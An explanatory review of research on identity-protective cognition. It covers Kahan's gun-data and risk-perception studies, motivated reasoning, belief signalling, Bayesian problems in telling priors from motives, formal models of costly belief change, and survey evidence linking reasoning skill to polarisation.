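# Identity-protective cognition: how fear of social costs bends reasoning about evidence, and whether reassurance reduces it

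## What identity-protective cognition means

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to accept or dismiss evidence to keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. The group may be a political party, a church, a profession or a looser circle of people who share a way of life. Researchers in psychology, political science and law use the idea to explain why disputes over facts, such as whether a gun law reduces crime, can persist even when good evidence is easy to find.

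A Democrat who favours gun control might come across a study of American cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Read correctly, the study's table shows that crime was more likely to rise in the cities with a ban. The Democrat may accept the result, look for a flaw in it, or stop after a quick look that suggests the ban worked. A Republican is in the same position if the table, read correctly, suggests that the ban worked.

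In 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues put 1,111 American adults in roughly this situation, using invented data, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Their table gave the number of cities with a ban where crime fell and the number where it rose, and the same two counts for cities without a ban. Finding the right answer requires comparing the ratio of falls to rises in the two groups of cities. Most people compare only two of the four numbers, so the researchers chose figures for which the common shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Participants who disliked the answer a shortcut gave had more reason to keep working than those who liked it.

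Kahan and colleagues tested a social explanation. People depend on others who share their moral outlook, and holding a belief that those others reject can put those relationships at risk. Kahan and colleagues stress that the conditions for this are rare. People have a reason to protect their identity by answering a factual question one way only when the answer has come to signal membership in a group. Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, or over the radiation from mobile phones.

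### A form of motivated reasoning

Identity-protective cognition is a form of motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach some conclusion affects how a person seeks or weighs evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Most later work relies on this distinction. In identity-protective cognition, the goal is directional, and the answer the person wants is their group's.

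According to Kunda, people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their search for support is biased. For example, students who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, without noticing that they could also recall evidence for the opposite conclusion. The reasoning feels objective to them. But people often have to accept a conclusion they dislike when the argument for it is strong enough.

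Kahan, a Yale law professor and the idea's main proponent, illustrates the point in *Neutral Principles, Motivated Cognition, and Some Problems for Constitutional Law* (2011) with a classic 1950s psychology experiment. Students from two Ivy League colleges watched a film of a football game between their schools and judged disputed refereeing calls. The best predictor of whether a student agreed with a call was which team it helped. The students wanted to side with their college, but they apparently did not know that this wish was affecting what they saw.

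In politics, Kahan expects the same motive to lead people to look for information that supports their group's position, judge arguments by whether they suit them, and credit insiders with more knowledge and honesty than outsiders. Careful thinkers are not exempt, because analytical skill also helps people find justifications. Telling people to be objective does not necessarily help. Kahan cites studies in which such instructions made people more resistant to unwelcome information, presumably because they already considered their group's view objective.

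Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s objected that prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. A student who has always known the home team to play clean has some reason to doubt a foul, even without wanting the team to be innocent. Likewise, a Democrat who has read ten studies in favour of gun bans has some reason to doubt one against them. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, accepts that confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition are easy to confuse. Confirmation bias means judging new evidence by what one already believes, while identity-protective cognition means judging it by how accepting it would affect one's agreement with the group. Since the group helped to form the earlier beliefs, both usually lead to the same judgment, and it takes an experiment designed for the purpose to distinguish them.

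### Where the term came from

The term came out of research on risk. Surveys in the United States had repeatedly found that white men worried less than women and minorities about dangers as varied as pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. Researchers called this the white-male effect. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) found the existing explanations inadequate. The differences persisted after researchers controlled for education, and men and women differed even among scientists who specialise in risk. The idea that women worry more because they care for others could not explain why African-American men gave answers similar to women's. Feeling powerless and distrusting the government accounted for only part of the difference.

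Earlier studies had found that the effect came from a distinct set of very unworried white men, who tended to hold individualistic and anti-egalitarian views. Kahan and colleagues explained this by combining the cultural theory of risk with social psychology's research on how group membership affects thinking. The cultural theory, associated with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, holds that people notice or ignore dangers in ways that support their preferred form of society. The psychological research supplied a mechanism. If owning guns or running a factory is part of a man's role in life, the claim that guns or factories are dangerous is also a criticism of him, so he has a motive to reject it. The results of their survey of 1,800 people fitted this account. They thought the same was true of women, African Americans and egalitarian white men, who faced threats of their own over other risks.

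In that work, the groups were cultural and defined by two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Later studies more often sort people by party or ideology, partly because other researchers do. In an online essay on measuring motivated reasoning, Kahan remarks that very few people define themselves by an ideological group. He says their real ties are to other people who happen to share their political values, and that a party label is a decent proxy for those ties. Comparing Democrats with Republicans therefore measures the relevant groups only indirectly.

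### Worth, attachment and standing

"Identity" covers three things a person might want to protect. The first is self-worth. If people respect themselves partly because they belong to a decent and sensible group, evidence that the group has been wrong hurts even in private. The second is attachment, the bond that made the football students want to be on their college's side. The third is standing with other members, who can respond to dissent with social sanction, meaning rejection, criticism, exclusion or a loss of trust.

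Suppose the Democrat with the gun study is alone and certain that nobody will learn what he or she concluded. Their standing with others is then safe, but the motives of self-worth and attachment are as strong as before. A promise of privacy should therefore help a person who fears sanction but do little for one who is defending self-respect. An exercise that boosts self-respect should do roughly the reverse.

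Researchers do not always separate these. Kahan (2011) deliberately combines them, since membership in an important group can serve all of them at once. He also adds another route, in which every member loses some esteem when outsiders come to believe something that damages the group's reputation. In the 2013 gun study, Kahan and colleagues emphasized standing, and listed distrust among peers, stigma in the community, and even lost economic opportunities as penalties a dissenter might face. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) focus more narrowly on a reputation for loyalty. They argue that because loyalty is easy to question and hard to prove, people who change their minds assume that even a small departure from the party's view will look like betrayal.

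An experiment may show conclusively that partisans interpret a table of data in a partisan way without showing which motive caused this, or whether fear of social costs contributed at all.

### Belief, statement and the reading of evidence

A person's private beliefs, statements to others and reading of a piece of evidence may not match, and many studies measure only one of the three. Participants in the gun experiment said which result the numbers supported, so their answers show how they read the evidence. Someone could answer correctly and still believe, on other grounds, that gun bans work.

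The opposite mistake is more common. Researchers show participants a study that contradicts their view, and when the participants don't change their minds, the researchers infer that they read it unfairly. Kahan points out that this doesn't follow, because two people can give a study the same weight and still disagree afterwards if they started far apart.

People can come to doubt a position and still resist saying so publicly. In *Why Is It So Hard To Admit When You're Wrong?*, a writer for the libertarian magazine *Reason* describes growing steadily more uneasy about the death penalty while feeling a powerful reluctance to announce a change of position.

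Spelman and colleagues ran a pilot survey of 131 partisans who had moved away from their party's typical view on some issue during the previous year. Those who expected a harsher reaction from fellow partisans were somewhat more likely to keep quiet about the change (the correlation was weak, at 0.22). This is evidence about self-censorship, which is withholding a view one holds because of how others may react. It doesn't show whether fear of sanction distorts reasoning, because everyone in the survey had already changed their mind, and anyone whom fear had kept from doing so would not have qualified.

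Some survey respondents may also pick an answer to show support for their side, even if they don't believe it. Researchers call this expressive responding.

### The chain of four claims

It would be good news if people reasoned badly about politics partly because they feared a backlash that was never going to come. Somebody could simply tell them so. That hope depends on four claims:

1. People read the same evidence differently according to their group.
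2. An expected social cost is part of the reason.
3. People overestimate that cost.
4. Lowering the expectation makes their reading of evidence less biased.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the next is false. Partisans might read a table differently only because of their prior beliefs, or to protect their self-respect. They might greatly overestimate how hostile their friends would be, yet still read the table correctly and keep their conclusions to themselves. And if some of the hostility is real, they would still have something to fear even if they estimated it accurately.

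Spelman and colleagues mostly study how people overestimate social sanctions. Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, partisans expected more rejection for changing their minds than fellow partisans said they would impose, or did impose. This difference is the perception gap. A short exercise in which people reflected on their past loyalty to the party narrowed the gap but did not close it. That is encouraging, but the exercise changed what people expect, and they could expect a kinder reception yet misread the gun table as before. Only a study that measures both the expectation and the reading could rule this out.

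### Terms used in the experiments

Random assignment means chance decides which participants get which version of a study, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. In one experiment, Spelman and colleagues randomly assigned 500 partisans either to predict how a fellow party member would react if they switched sides on abortion, immigration or guns, or to report their own reaction to a member who had switched. If people had chosen their own role, the anxious ones might have gathered in one group. Researchers can't randomly assign a person's party, however, so the Democrats and Republicans they compare also differ in many other ways.

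A neutral control group does the same task with the political content removed. Kahan and colleagues gave some participants a table about a skin cream instead of the one about guns. If both parties read the skin-cream table equally well, a difference in arithmetic skill cannot explain why they read the gun table differently.

An interaction is present when the size of one effect depends on something else. Spelman and colleagues found that the rejection people expected exceeded what others reported by 1.81 points on a seven-point scale when the issue was partisan, and by 0.81 points when it was not. The one-point difference between these gaps is the interaction. The 0.81-point gap suggests that people are somewhat too pessimistic about disagreement even when no party loyalty is at stake.

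The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are within the groups. It lets readers compare results from studies that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. In the experiment with 500 partisans, expected rejection averaged 3.95 and reported rejection 2.59, with a standard deviation of about 1.59 in each group. The difference of 1.36, divided by 1.59, gives a d of about 0.86. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person making a prediction expected more rejection than about four in five people in the other group reported.

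## Why a social cost could change a belief, and how to detect it

A social cost can affect what people believe only if it matters more to them than being right. Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that it usually does when the facts are politically charged.

### The cost of being wrong and the cost of dissent

A voter who wrongly believes that carbon emissions are not warming the planet suffers almost no harm from the mistake, because one person's driving, shopping and voting have too little effect to change the climate or decide whether a carbon tax passes. Joshi adds in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents* that even when a whole society gets such a question wrong, each member bears only a fraction of the damage. By contrast, a house buyer who is wrong about the state of the roof pays for all the repairs.

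If friends and colleagues treat a view on climate change as a sign of whose side someone is on, a person who disagrees with them can lose their emotional and material support. Kahan concludes that it is rational for individuals to process information in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's, whether or not those beliefs are true. He explains that the most numerate people are often the most divided because good reasoners can do this more effectively.

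When everyone reasons this way, the public is worse off, because policy does depend on what millions of people believe. Opposing groups fail to converge on the best evidence, and all of them live with the resulting policies. Yet no single person has a reason to stop, since they would face the social consequences alone and the policy would stay the same. Kahan calls this a tragedy of the science communication commons, by analogy with herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding one more animal.

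Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, distinguishes instrumental rationality, doing what serves one's goals, from epistemic rationality, forming beliefs that respond to the evidence. Kahan's citizen is rational only in the instrumental sense. In a talk posted by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan traces the argument to a dispute with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to give more power to insulated expert agencies. If Kahan is right, better thinking skills won't help much while the social incentives stay as they are.

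The argument applies only where being wrong does little harm to the person who is wrong. In his short essay *Thoughts for Sale*, the philosopher Eric Funkhouser gives the example of Covid scepticism, which may please a sceptic's friends but does harm when it leads the sceptic to refuse a vaccine. Even if a belief would benefit someone, that doesn't show that people can acquire it for that reason.

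### Why not stay silent, or lie?

Friends can judge people's beliefs only by what they say and do. A Democrat could therefore correctly accept that a study counts against gun bans and keep their friends by saying nothing about it. Why, then, should a penalty on speech affect private belief?

Joshi, drawing on Funkhouser's work, lists several disadvantages of believing one thing and saying another. Others may notice the insincerity in a person's face or voice. The person has to keep track of who is listening and maintain two accounts for different audiences. People who think of themselves as honest will also feel uncomfortable. Someone who sincerely believes what the group believes avoids these problems.

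Funkhouser (2020), in *A tribal mind*, goes further and proposes that some beliefs are signals. In biology, a signal is a trait whose function is to convey information, as a lion's roar conveys its size. On this view, some beliefs function to be detected by others and to influence their behavior, mainly so that the believer gains from looking like a good member of the group. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, explains that this is possible because people constantly infer one another's thoughts. If a group rewards people it thinks hold a belief, and people are fairly good at inferring what others believe, then holding the belief is a reliable way to get the reward.

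The philosopher Daniel Williams makes a broader claim in *Socially adaptive belief* that people unconsciously anticipate how others will react to a belief, and that this helps determine whether they form it. It matters that the process is unconscious, because hardly anyone could decide to believe that gun bans work just to please friends. Kunda argued that people still need plausible reasons for the conclusion they want. Williams calls this limit the "rationalisation constraint" in an interview summarised in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. For example, a motivated reader can find a flaw in a study of gun bans much more easily than deny that the study exists.

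These replies work better against lying than against silence. Someone who never discusses guns has no false account to keep up and little chance of being caught out. Silence brings a social penalty mainly in groups that expect their members to declare a view. The size of that penalty has to be measured, because the theory doesn't predict it.

People may also be able to send the signal by only pretending to believe. Hear This Idea describes a poll in which 62% of Democrats said they would rather a meteor wiped out humanity than see Donald Trump re-elected. Williams thinks almost none of them meant it. He also discusses "Pizzagate", the conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were linked to a trafficking ring in a Washington pizzeria. Almost none of its tens of thousands of proponents called the police or went to look, and most of those who did anything left one-star reviews. Williams reads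 this gap between belief and action as a mark of a signalling belief, but the gap would also be expected if most of these people did not quite believe the story.

*Showing our seams*, a published reply to Funkhouser, accepts much of his case but argues that it is too narrow because it leaves out signals that people send to themselves and states of mind that fall short of full belief. If social pressure mostly produces these weaker states, there may be less distorted reasoning for reassurance to correct than surveys suggest. And people who hold a belief to reassure themselves of their own loyalty could keep it even after learning that their friends are tolerant.

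In his 2023 paper, Williams argues instead that people who identify with a party want it to win, so they unconsciously look for ways to defend it, as a press secretary would. He cites experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to argue for a position, and their beliefs soon shifted towards it. A person who regularly defends the party over dinner may therefore come to believe their own arguments. Williams distinguishes wanting to help the party from wanting to signal loyalty to it. Learning that other members would forgive dissent would not remove the desire to help.

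### How an inflated fear leads to silence

An exaggerated fear of rejection can keep someone quiet when speaking up would be worthwhile. Suppose the Democrat has understood the gun study and is deciding whether to tell friends. In this invented example, being open is worth 20 points and rejection would take away 50. If the real chance of rejection is 20%, the expected loss is 10 points, so speaking up has a net gain of 10. If the Democrat thinks the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 30 points, so speaking up seems to lose 10 overall and the Democrat stays quiet.

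The break-even point is 40%. Reassurance that lowers the estimate from 60% to 45% would therefore leave behaviour unchanged, although it would count as a success in a survey. Lowering the estimate to 35% would be enough to change behaviour.

So far this concerns only disclosure. To bring in belief, suppose that hiding a changed mind costs 5 points and, as in Kahan's argument, being right brings no personal benefit. The options then look like this:

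| Option | Expected value if rejection seems 60% likely | Expected value if rejection seems 20% likely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept the evidence and say so | −10 | +10 |
| Accept the evidence and keep quiet | −5 | −5 |
| Dismiss the evidence | 0 | 0 |

The Democrat does best to dismiss the evidence if they use the inflated estimate, but to accept it and speak if they use the accurate one. This result depends on the 5-point penalty for hiding. Without that penalty, accepting the evidence quietly would be just as good as dismissing it, and fear of rejection would give the Democrat no reason to misread the evidence.

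Silence can also spread. When everyone is afraid to speak, the group looks unanimous, which makes dissent seem even more dangerous, as Hyland and Albarracin (2025) point out in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*. Joshi illustrates a further effect with an urn of red and blue marbles. Someone draws ten from the top and gets eight blue, which suggests that most are blue. Then they learn that the red marbles contain iron filings and that somebody shook the urn before the draw, so the red ones probably sank. In the same way, if people hold back evidence against the group's view, even an honest listener gets a skewed sample. Social penalties can therefore distort a group's beliefs without biasing how any one member weighs evidence.

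### Why the final belief doesn't reveal the motive

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes it possible to separate what people thought beforehand from the weight they give new evidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the evidence is considered. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

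Suppose a study is four times as probable if gun bans fail to reduce crime as it is if they succeed. Three readers consider the claim that the bans fail:

| Reader | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio used | Posterior odds | Final belief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest, undecided | 1:1 | 4 | 4:1 | 80% |
| Identity-protecting, undecided | 1:1 | 1 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Honest, initially doubtful | 1:4 | 4 | 1:1 | 50% |

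The identity-protecting reader ignored the study, while the doubtful reader gave it full weight and moved from 20% to 50%. A researcher who asked only for their final beliefs could not tell them apart.

Asking before and after would help in this case but doesn't solve the problem in general. Kahan illustrates this with six imaginary people who read a study supporting human-caused climate change and agree that it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. At the start, two of the three Democrats and one of the three Republicans think the claim is more likely true than false. Afterwards all three Democrats do, but still only one Republican does. The parties have moved further apart although nobody reasoned unfairly. One Republican started at odds of 100 to 1 against the claim, so tripling the odds in its favour still left them at about 33 to 1 against. The other two had already taken the study into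 account, so they were right not to count it again.

Trust creates a similar problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the researchers would have reported the same result whatever they found. An honest study would produce that result 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. Allowing for possible dishonesty raises those figures to 90% and 60%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. A reader who starts at 50% confidence in the claim should then end at 60% instead of 80%. A reader certain that the researchers would have reported the result regardless should use a ratio of 1, the same ratio the identity-protecting reader uses.

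### Kahan's test and the objection from priors

Kahan proposes keeping the evidence the same and changing what it means for people's identity. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions of a study in which the same evidence either supports or threatens their group's position, then measure how much weight the participants give it. The researchers don't need to show that anyone changed their mind about the issue.

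One experiment he describes tested how reading about geoengineering, meaning technological ways to limit global warming, affected people's ratings of the evidence for global warming. People with pro-market values tended to be sceptical about climate change, which they associated with restrictions on business, but they rated the evidence as much stronger after reading about geoengineering. People with anti-market values found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter emission limits. Ordinary confirmation bias does not easily explain the change, because news about a possible remedy provides little evidence about whether the planet is warming.

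In other experiments of this type, changing what evidence means for a group also changes which prior beliefs are relevant. Williams discusses one in which people watched the same film of a protest. Some thought the protesters opposed abortion and others thought they supported gay rights, and viewers disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened passers-by. The viewers may have wanted their own side to look good, but they may also have sincerely believed that their side behaves better and used that belief to interpret an ambiguous scene. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, concludes that standard designs often undermine claims about the cause for reasons like this.

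The psychologist Keith Stanovich has suggested that the prior beliefs could themselves be the product of motivated reasoning, but Williams replies that the experiments contain no information about where participants' beliefs came from. Trust in a source could also be the product of motivated reasoning. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* presents a formal model that links beliefs about a favoured politician to beliefs about the newspapers that report on that politician. Someone who wants to think well of the politician may conclude that the newspapers are biased, and the distrust will then look like an honest reason to ignore them.

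But deferring to one's community can be sensible. Joshi describes the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that other people's beliefs are evidence. For example, Native American communities prepared corn with an alkali solution, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. They explained the practice as custom, and it protected them even though they didn't know the chemistry. Joshi answers that deference has also sustained slavery and witch-burning, and that social pressure rewards loyalty whether or not the group is right.

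Williams thinks better experiments will help but will never rule out every alternative, because an inventive critic can always attribute some prior belief to the participants that would explain the results. He would judge the theories by how much they explain. During the Iraq war, for instance, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on how many Americans had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. But they disagreed about whether the number of deaths was high and why the weapons were missing, and each side's answers suited its party. A desire to defend the party explains that pattern well. Relying on different news sources could also explain some of it, though Williams finds it odd that people seeking only accuracy would trust openly partisan outlets.

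Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must change the motive experimentally, and that nobody has yet done so cleanly. The geoengineering study changed whether the evidence seemed to threaten business or support regulation, but participants could have cared about that without fearing anyone's disapproval. A direct test of the social-cost explanation would change how much rejection people expect, keep the evidence and its source the same, and measure how they weigh the evidence in private.

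### Two recent formal models

Hyland and Albarracin treat changing one's mind as a costly act. In their model, a person settles on the belief with the highest value:

**value = appeal of the belief + α × fit with the evidence − λ × distance from the old belief**

The appeal of a belief can include emotional comfort and acceptance by a group. α sets how much the person cares about explaining the evidence, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the old belief. The distance between the old and new beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If λ is zero, the person can believe whatever suits them best, and if it is infinite, they never change their mind. When all beliefs are equally appealing and α and λ both equal 1, the person follows Bayes' rule.

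For the simple preferences in their simulations, the model reduces to an extended version of that rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(−u/λ)**

Here u is how much more the person would like the claim to be false than true. If α and λ are both 1 and u is about 1.39, the last term is one quarter. For the undecided reader with a likelihood ratio of 4, this cancels the evidence and leaves the reader at 50%. A reader with a prior of 1:4 and no preference would also end at 50%, so it is just as hard to tell motives from priors with this model.

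In one simulation, two agents started with the same belief and saw the same evidence but preferred opposite conclusions. Their final beliefs were far apart when α and λ were low, and closer together as either number rose, though not necessarily at the answer Bayes' rule would give. This happens because, in the formula, a high λ keeps both agents near their starting belief, while a high α pulls both towards the evidence.

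Oddly, the model also implies that irrelevant evidence would lower the undecided reader's belief from 50% to 20% with u at 1.39, because the preference acts even when the likelihood ratio is 1. This is wishful thinking, which is broader than misweighting evidence. Hyland and Albarracin cite the finding that partisans overestimate social sanctions, but their simulations use no human data and combine social acceptance with every other source of appeal. They leave group dynamics and testing on people to future work.

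In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model a person's mind on a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In their theory, people act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one, using what they have absorbed from their culture. The theory does not treat costs and benefits as basic quantities, and it regards standards of good reasoning as norms that vary between communities.

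Under this theory, a Democrat reading the gun study might first think that people like them are suspicious of such studies. That thought becomes part of the context for the next one, which might be to check how the researchers chose the cities, and they may end up with a respectable reason to dismiss the result. They don't have to think about losing friends at any point, because past frowns and gossip may have taught them what is appropriate long before they saw the study.

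Leibo and colleagues object that cost-benefit models depend on numbers the modeller has to choose, and that small changes can reverse the result. The disclosure example has this weakness, since lowering the estimated chance of rejection from 45% to 35% changes the result from staying silent to speaking. They don't deny that incentives affect behaviour, but claim to explain the same facts more simply. If both kinds of theory fit the same facts, those facts can't show which is right.

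The theories suggest different remedies. If people are responding to an expected social cost, credible news that the cost is low should help almost at once. If they are following a habit of thought attached to an identity, the same news might do little unless it also changed their idea of what people like them do, for example by showing them loyal members of their group who had changed their minds.

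## What surveys show about identity, factual belief and silence

If people fit their beliefs about danger to the groups they depend on, then knowing a person's group should help predict what that person fears. Kahan's team tested this in 2004 with the survey on the white-male effect. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), an early draft of the 2007 paper, describes the survey in detail.

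### Worldviews and the white-male effect

Interviewers telephoned 1,844 American adults, including an extra 242 African Americans to make comparisons by race more reliable, and asked how far they agreed with 32 statements. Half the statements measured hierarchy against egalitarianism, for example "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The other half measured individualism against solidarism (called communitarianism in later papers). These asked whether people should look after themselves or society should look after them. The researchers split the sample at the median of each scale to form four groups. Among white men, 49% were both hierarchical and individualistic, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of black women and 8% of black men.

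The survey also asked how serious the risks from nuclear power, global warming and pollution were. These are the average scores, with higher numbers meaning more worry and a standard deviation of 0.62 across the whole sample:

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
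| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among hierarchical individualists, white men scored 0.70 below black women, which is more than one standard deviation. Among egalitarian solidarists, the largest difference between any two groups was 0.15, small enough to be due to chance. Race and gender mattered much more in some worldviews than in others, which is called an interaction. The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Once they accounted for hierarchical white men, neither gender nor race predicted worry about the environment.

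In a later post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan attributes the whole effect to white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic, less than a sixth of the population. But in the draft's averages, white men were less worried than white women by almost the same amount among hierarchical solidarists (0.27 points) as among hierarchical individualists (0.29 points).

Kahan and colleagues inferred identity protection from the match between what people feared and their social roles. In a hierarchical way of life, men are more likely than women to gain respect by running businesses and public institutions, and hierarchical men were more inclined than hierarchical women to dismiss environmental risks. Hierarchical, individualistic white men were also the group most likely to consider guns safe.

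The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that these men are hard to frighten. They asked whether women who have abortions endanger their health, a risk that should worry hierarchical people more than others. The hierarchical groups were indeed the most worried. Among white respondents, hierarchical women were more worried than hierarchical men, and egalitarians of both sexes were much less worried. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that abortion rights seem to belittle motherhood, from which hierarchical women gain respect. A general lack of fear could not produce this reversal, so it is the survey's best evidence that identity affects how people judge risk.

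Unexpectedly, African Americans considered abortion more dangerous than white people did, even after the researchers allowed for worldview. When the researchers looked through the data again, they found that African Americans with strongly egalitarian views on inequality tended to hold more traditional views about gender. They suggested that African Americans might be distancing themselves from racist stereotypes about sexual behaviour, but they call this account conjectural. Because a theory about status can so easily explain a surprising result after the fact, the predictions they made beforehand deserve more weight.

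The survey did not measure the motive behind the link between worldview and fear. The 2005 draft attributes the link to "status anxiety", a fear that rival ways of life are gaining esteem at the expense of one's own. In the 2007 version, Kahan and colleagues attribute it to threats to identity. The survey answers fit both explanations, and the draft reports no question about how respondents' friends would react if they changed their minds. It also lists several other processes that could explain the link, including gut feelings, trust in like-minded people and how easily people recall examples that suit their outlook.

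### Reasoning skill and polarisation

Another possible reason for disputes over risk is that many people don't understand the science. If so, people who know more science and reason better with numbers should be closer to the scientists, and closer to one another. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, tested this on 1,540 American adults. A quiz on basic facts measured science literacy. Fourteen word problems measured numeracy, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first.)

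On a scale from 0 to 10, hierarchical individualists rated the risk from climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. People with higher scores on science and numeracy were slightly more worried if they were egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less worried if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people with the highest scores, and the same was true for nuclear power.

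These correlations are tiny. Skill accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in answers in one group and 1.4% in the other (the square of each correlation). Worldview made a large difference to people's answers, and skill changed that difference only a little. The result still counts against the idea that ignorance causes the dispute, because the gap would then be narrower among skilled people.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled people are better at defending their group's position, and that they do so to avoid trouble with their peers. Workers at an Oklahoma oil refinery, for example, might shun a colleague who worried about the climate. But the researchers call this interpretation provisional and say it needs to be tested in experiments. They did not measure how participants expected their own colleagues to react.

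For *Ability-related political polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Shoots-Reinhard, Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 1,267 US residents five times between February and July 2020, starting near the beginning of the dispute over Covid-19. Liberals reported more distress and saw greater risks than conservatives did, and these differences were larger among people with greater verbal ability. Numerical ability did not have the same effect. The researchers found a similar pattern in perceptions of Covid risk in a national sample of 4,494 people, and in attitudes to weapons bans and a public health insurance plan.

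This supports the broad finding that people with greater ability can be more polarised, but not the idea that skill with numbers is responsible. Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues suggest that how much verbal knowledge people have, or how they apply it, may matter instead. A large American experiment also found no link with numeracy (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*).

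### A wider range of scientific topics

Climate change may be unusual in how much it divides Democrats and Republicans. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific topics, including global warming, vaccines, genetically modified food, nuclear power and acupuncture. A separate group had judged all 17 to be politically divisive, but Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of them.

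Across all the topics, people who knew more basic science were more likely to agree with the scientific position (correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 in the two samples). The correlation with political ideology was much weaker (−0.14 and −0.15), with conservatives agreeing slightly less. But ideology was the stronger predictor for the four topics on which liberals tend to be closer to the scientific position, namely global warming, evolution, the Big Bang and whether biological sex is always clear-cut. Knowledge was the stronger predictor for the other 13 taken together.

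Pennycook and colleagues also combined three tests into a measure of "cognitive sophistication". The tests covered resistance to tempting wrong answers, willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence changes, and the ability to spot profound-sounding nonsense. Here is how that measure correlated with agreement with the scientific position on four of the topics:

| Topic | Democrats, first sample | Republicans, first sample | Democrats, second sample | Republicans, second sample |
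|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On vaccines and genetically modified food, better reasoners in both parties were closer to the scientific position. On global warming and evolution, Democrats who reasoned better were more likely to accept the scientific position, but Republicans who reasoned better were not, and in the second sample they were more likely to reject it. Better reasoners were also more likely to accept the Big Bang among Democrats and to reject it among Republicans. Of 34 tests, only these three showed correlations that clearly ran in opposite directions for the two parties.

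Whether this counts against identity-protective cognition depends on what the theory predicts. Pennycook and colleagues argue that if skilled partisans use their skill to defend their side, greater skill should push the two parties' beliefs in opposite directions. By that standard, the theory failed in 31 of 34 cases. On 12 of the 17 topics, the results met a weaker standard, that skill be related to belief differently in the two parties. A defender of the theory could say that good reasoning moves everyone towards the evidence but identity holds one party back, leaving a correlation near zero between skill and belief in that party.

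The acupuncture results are a good reason to be wary of the weaker standard. In the first sample, better reasoners were more sceptical of acupuncture only among Democrats, and in the second only among Republicans. The parties barely disagreed about acupuncture in either sample, so it is hard to see how either party's identity was at stake.

But Kahan expects identity to matter only where an answer has come to signal group membership, and few people lose friends over their views on detox diets. The three reversals occurred on topics with well-known political or religious divisions. They also appeared only in the second sample, in which nearly half the participants failed at least one attention check. The researchers kept those participants after finding that the main correlations were very similar without them.

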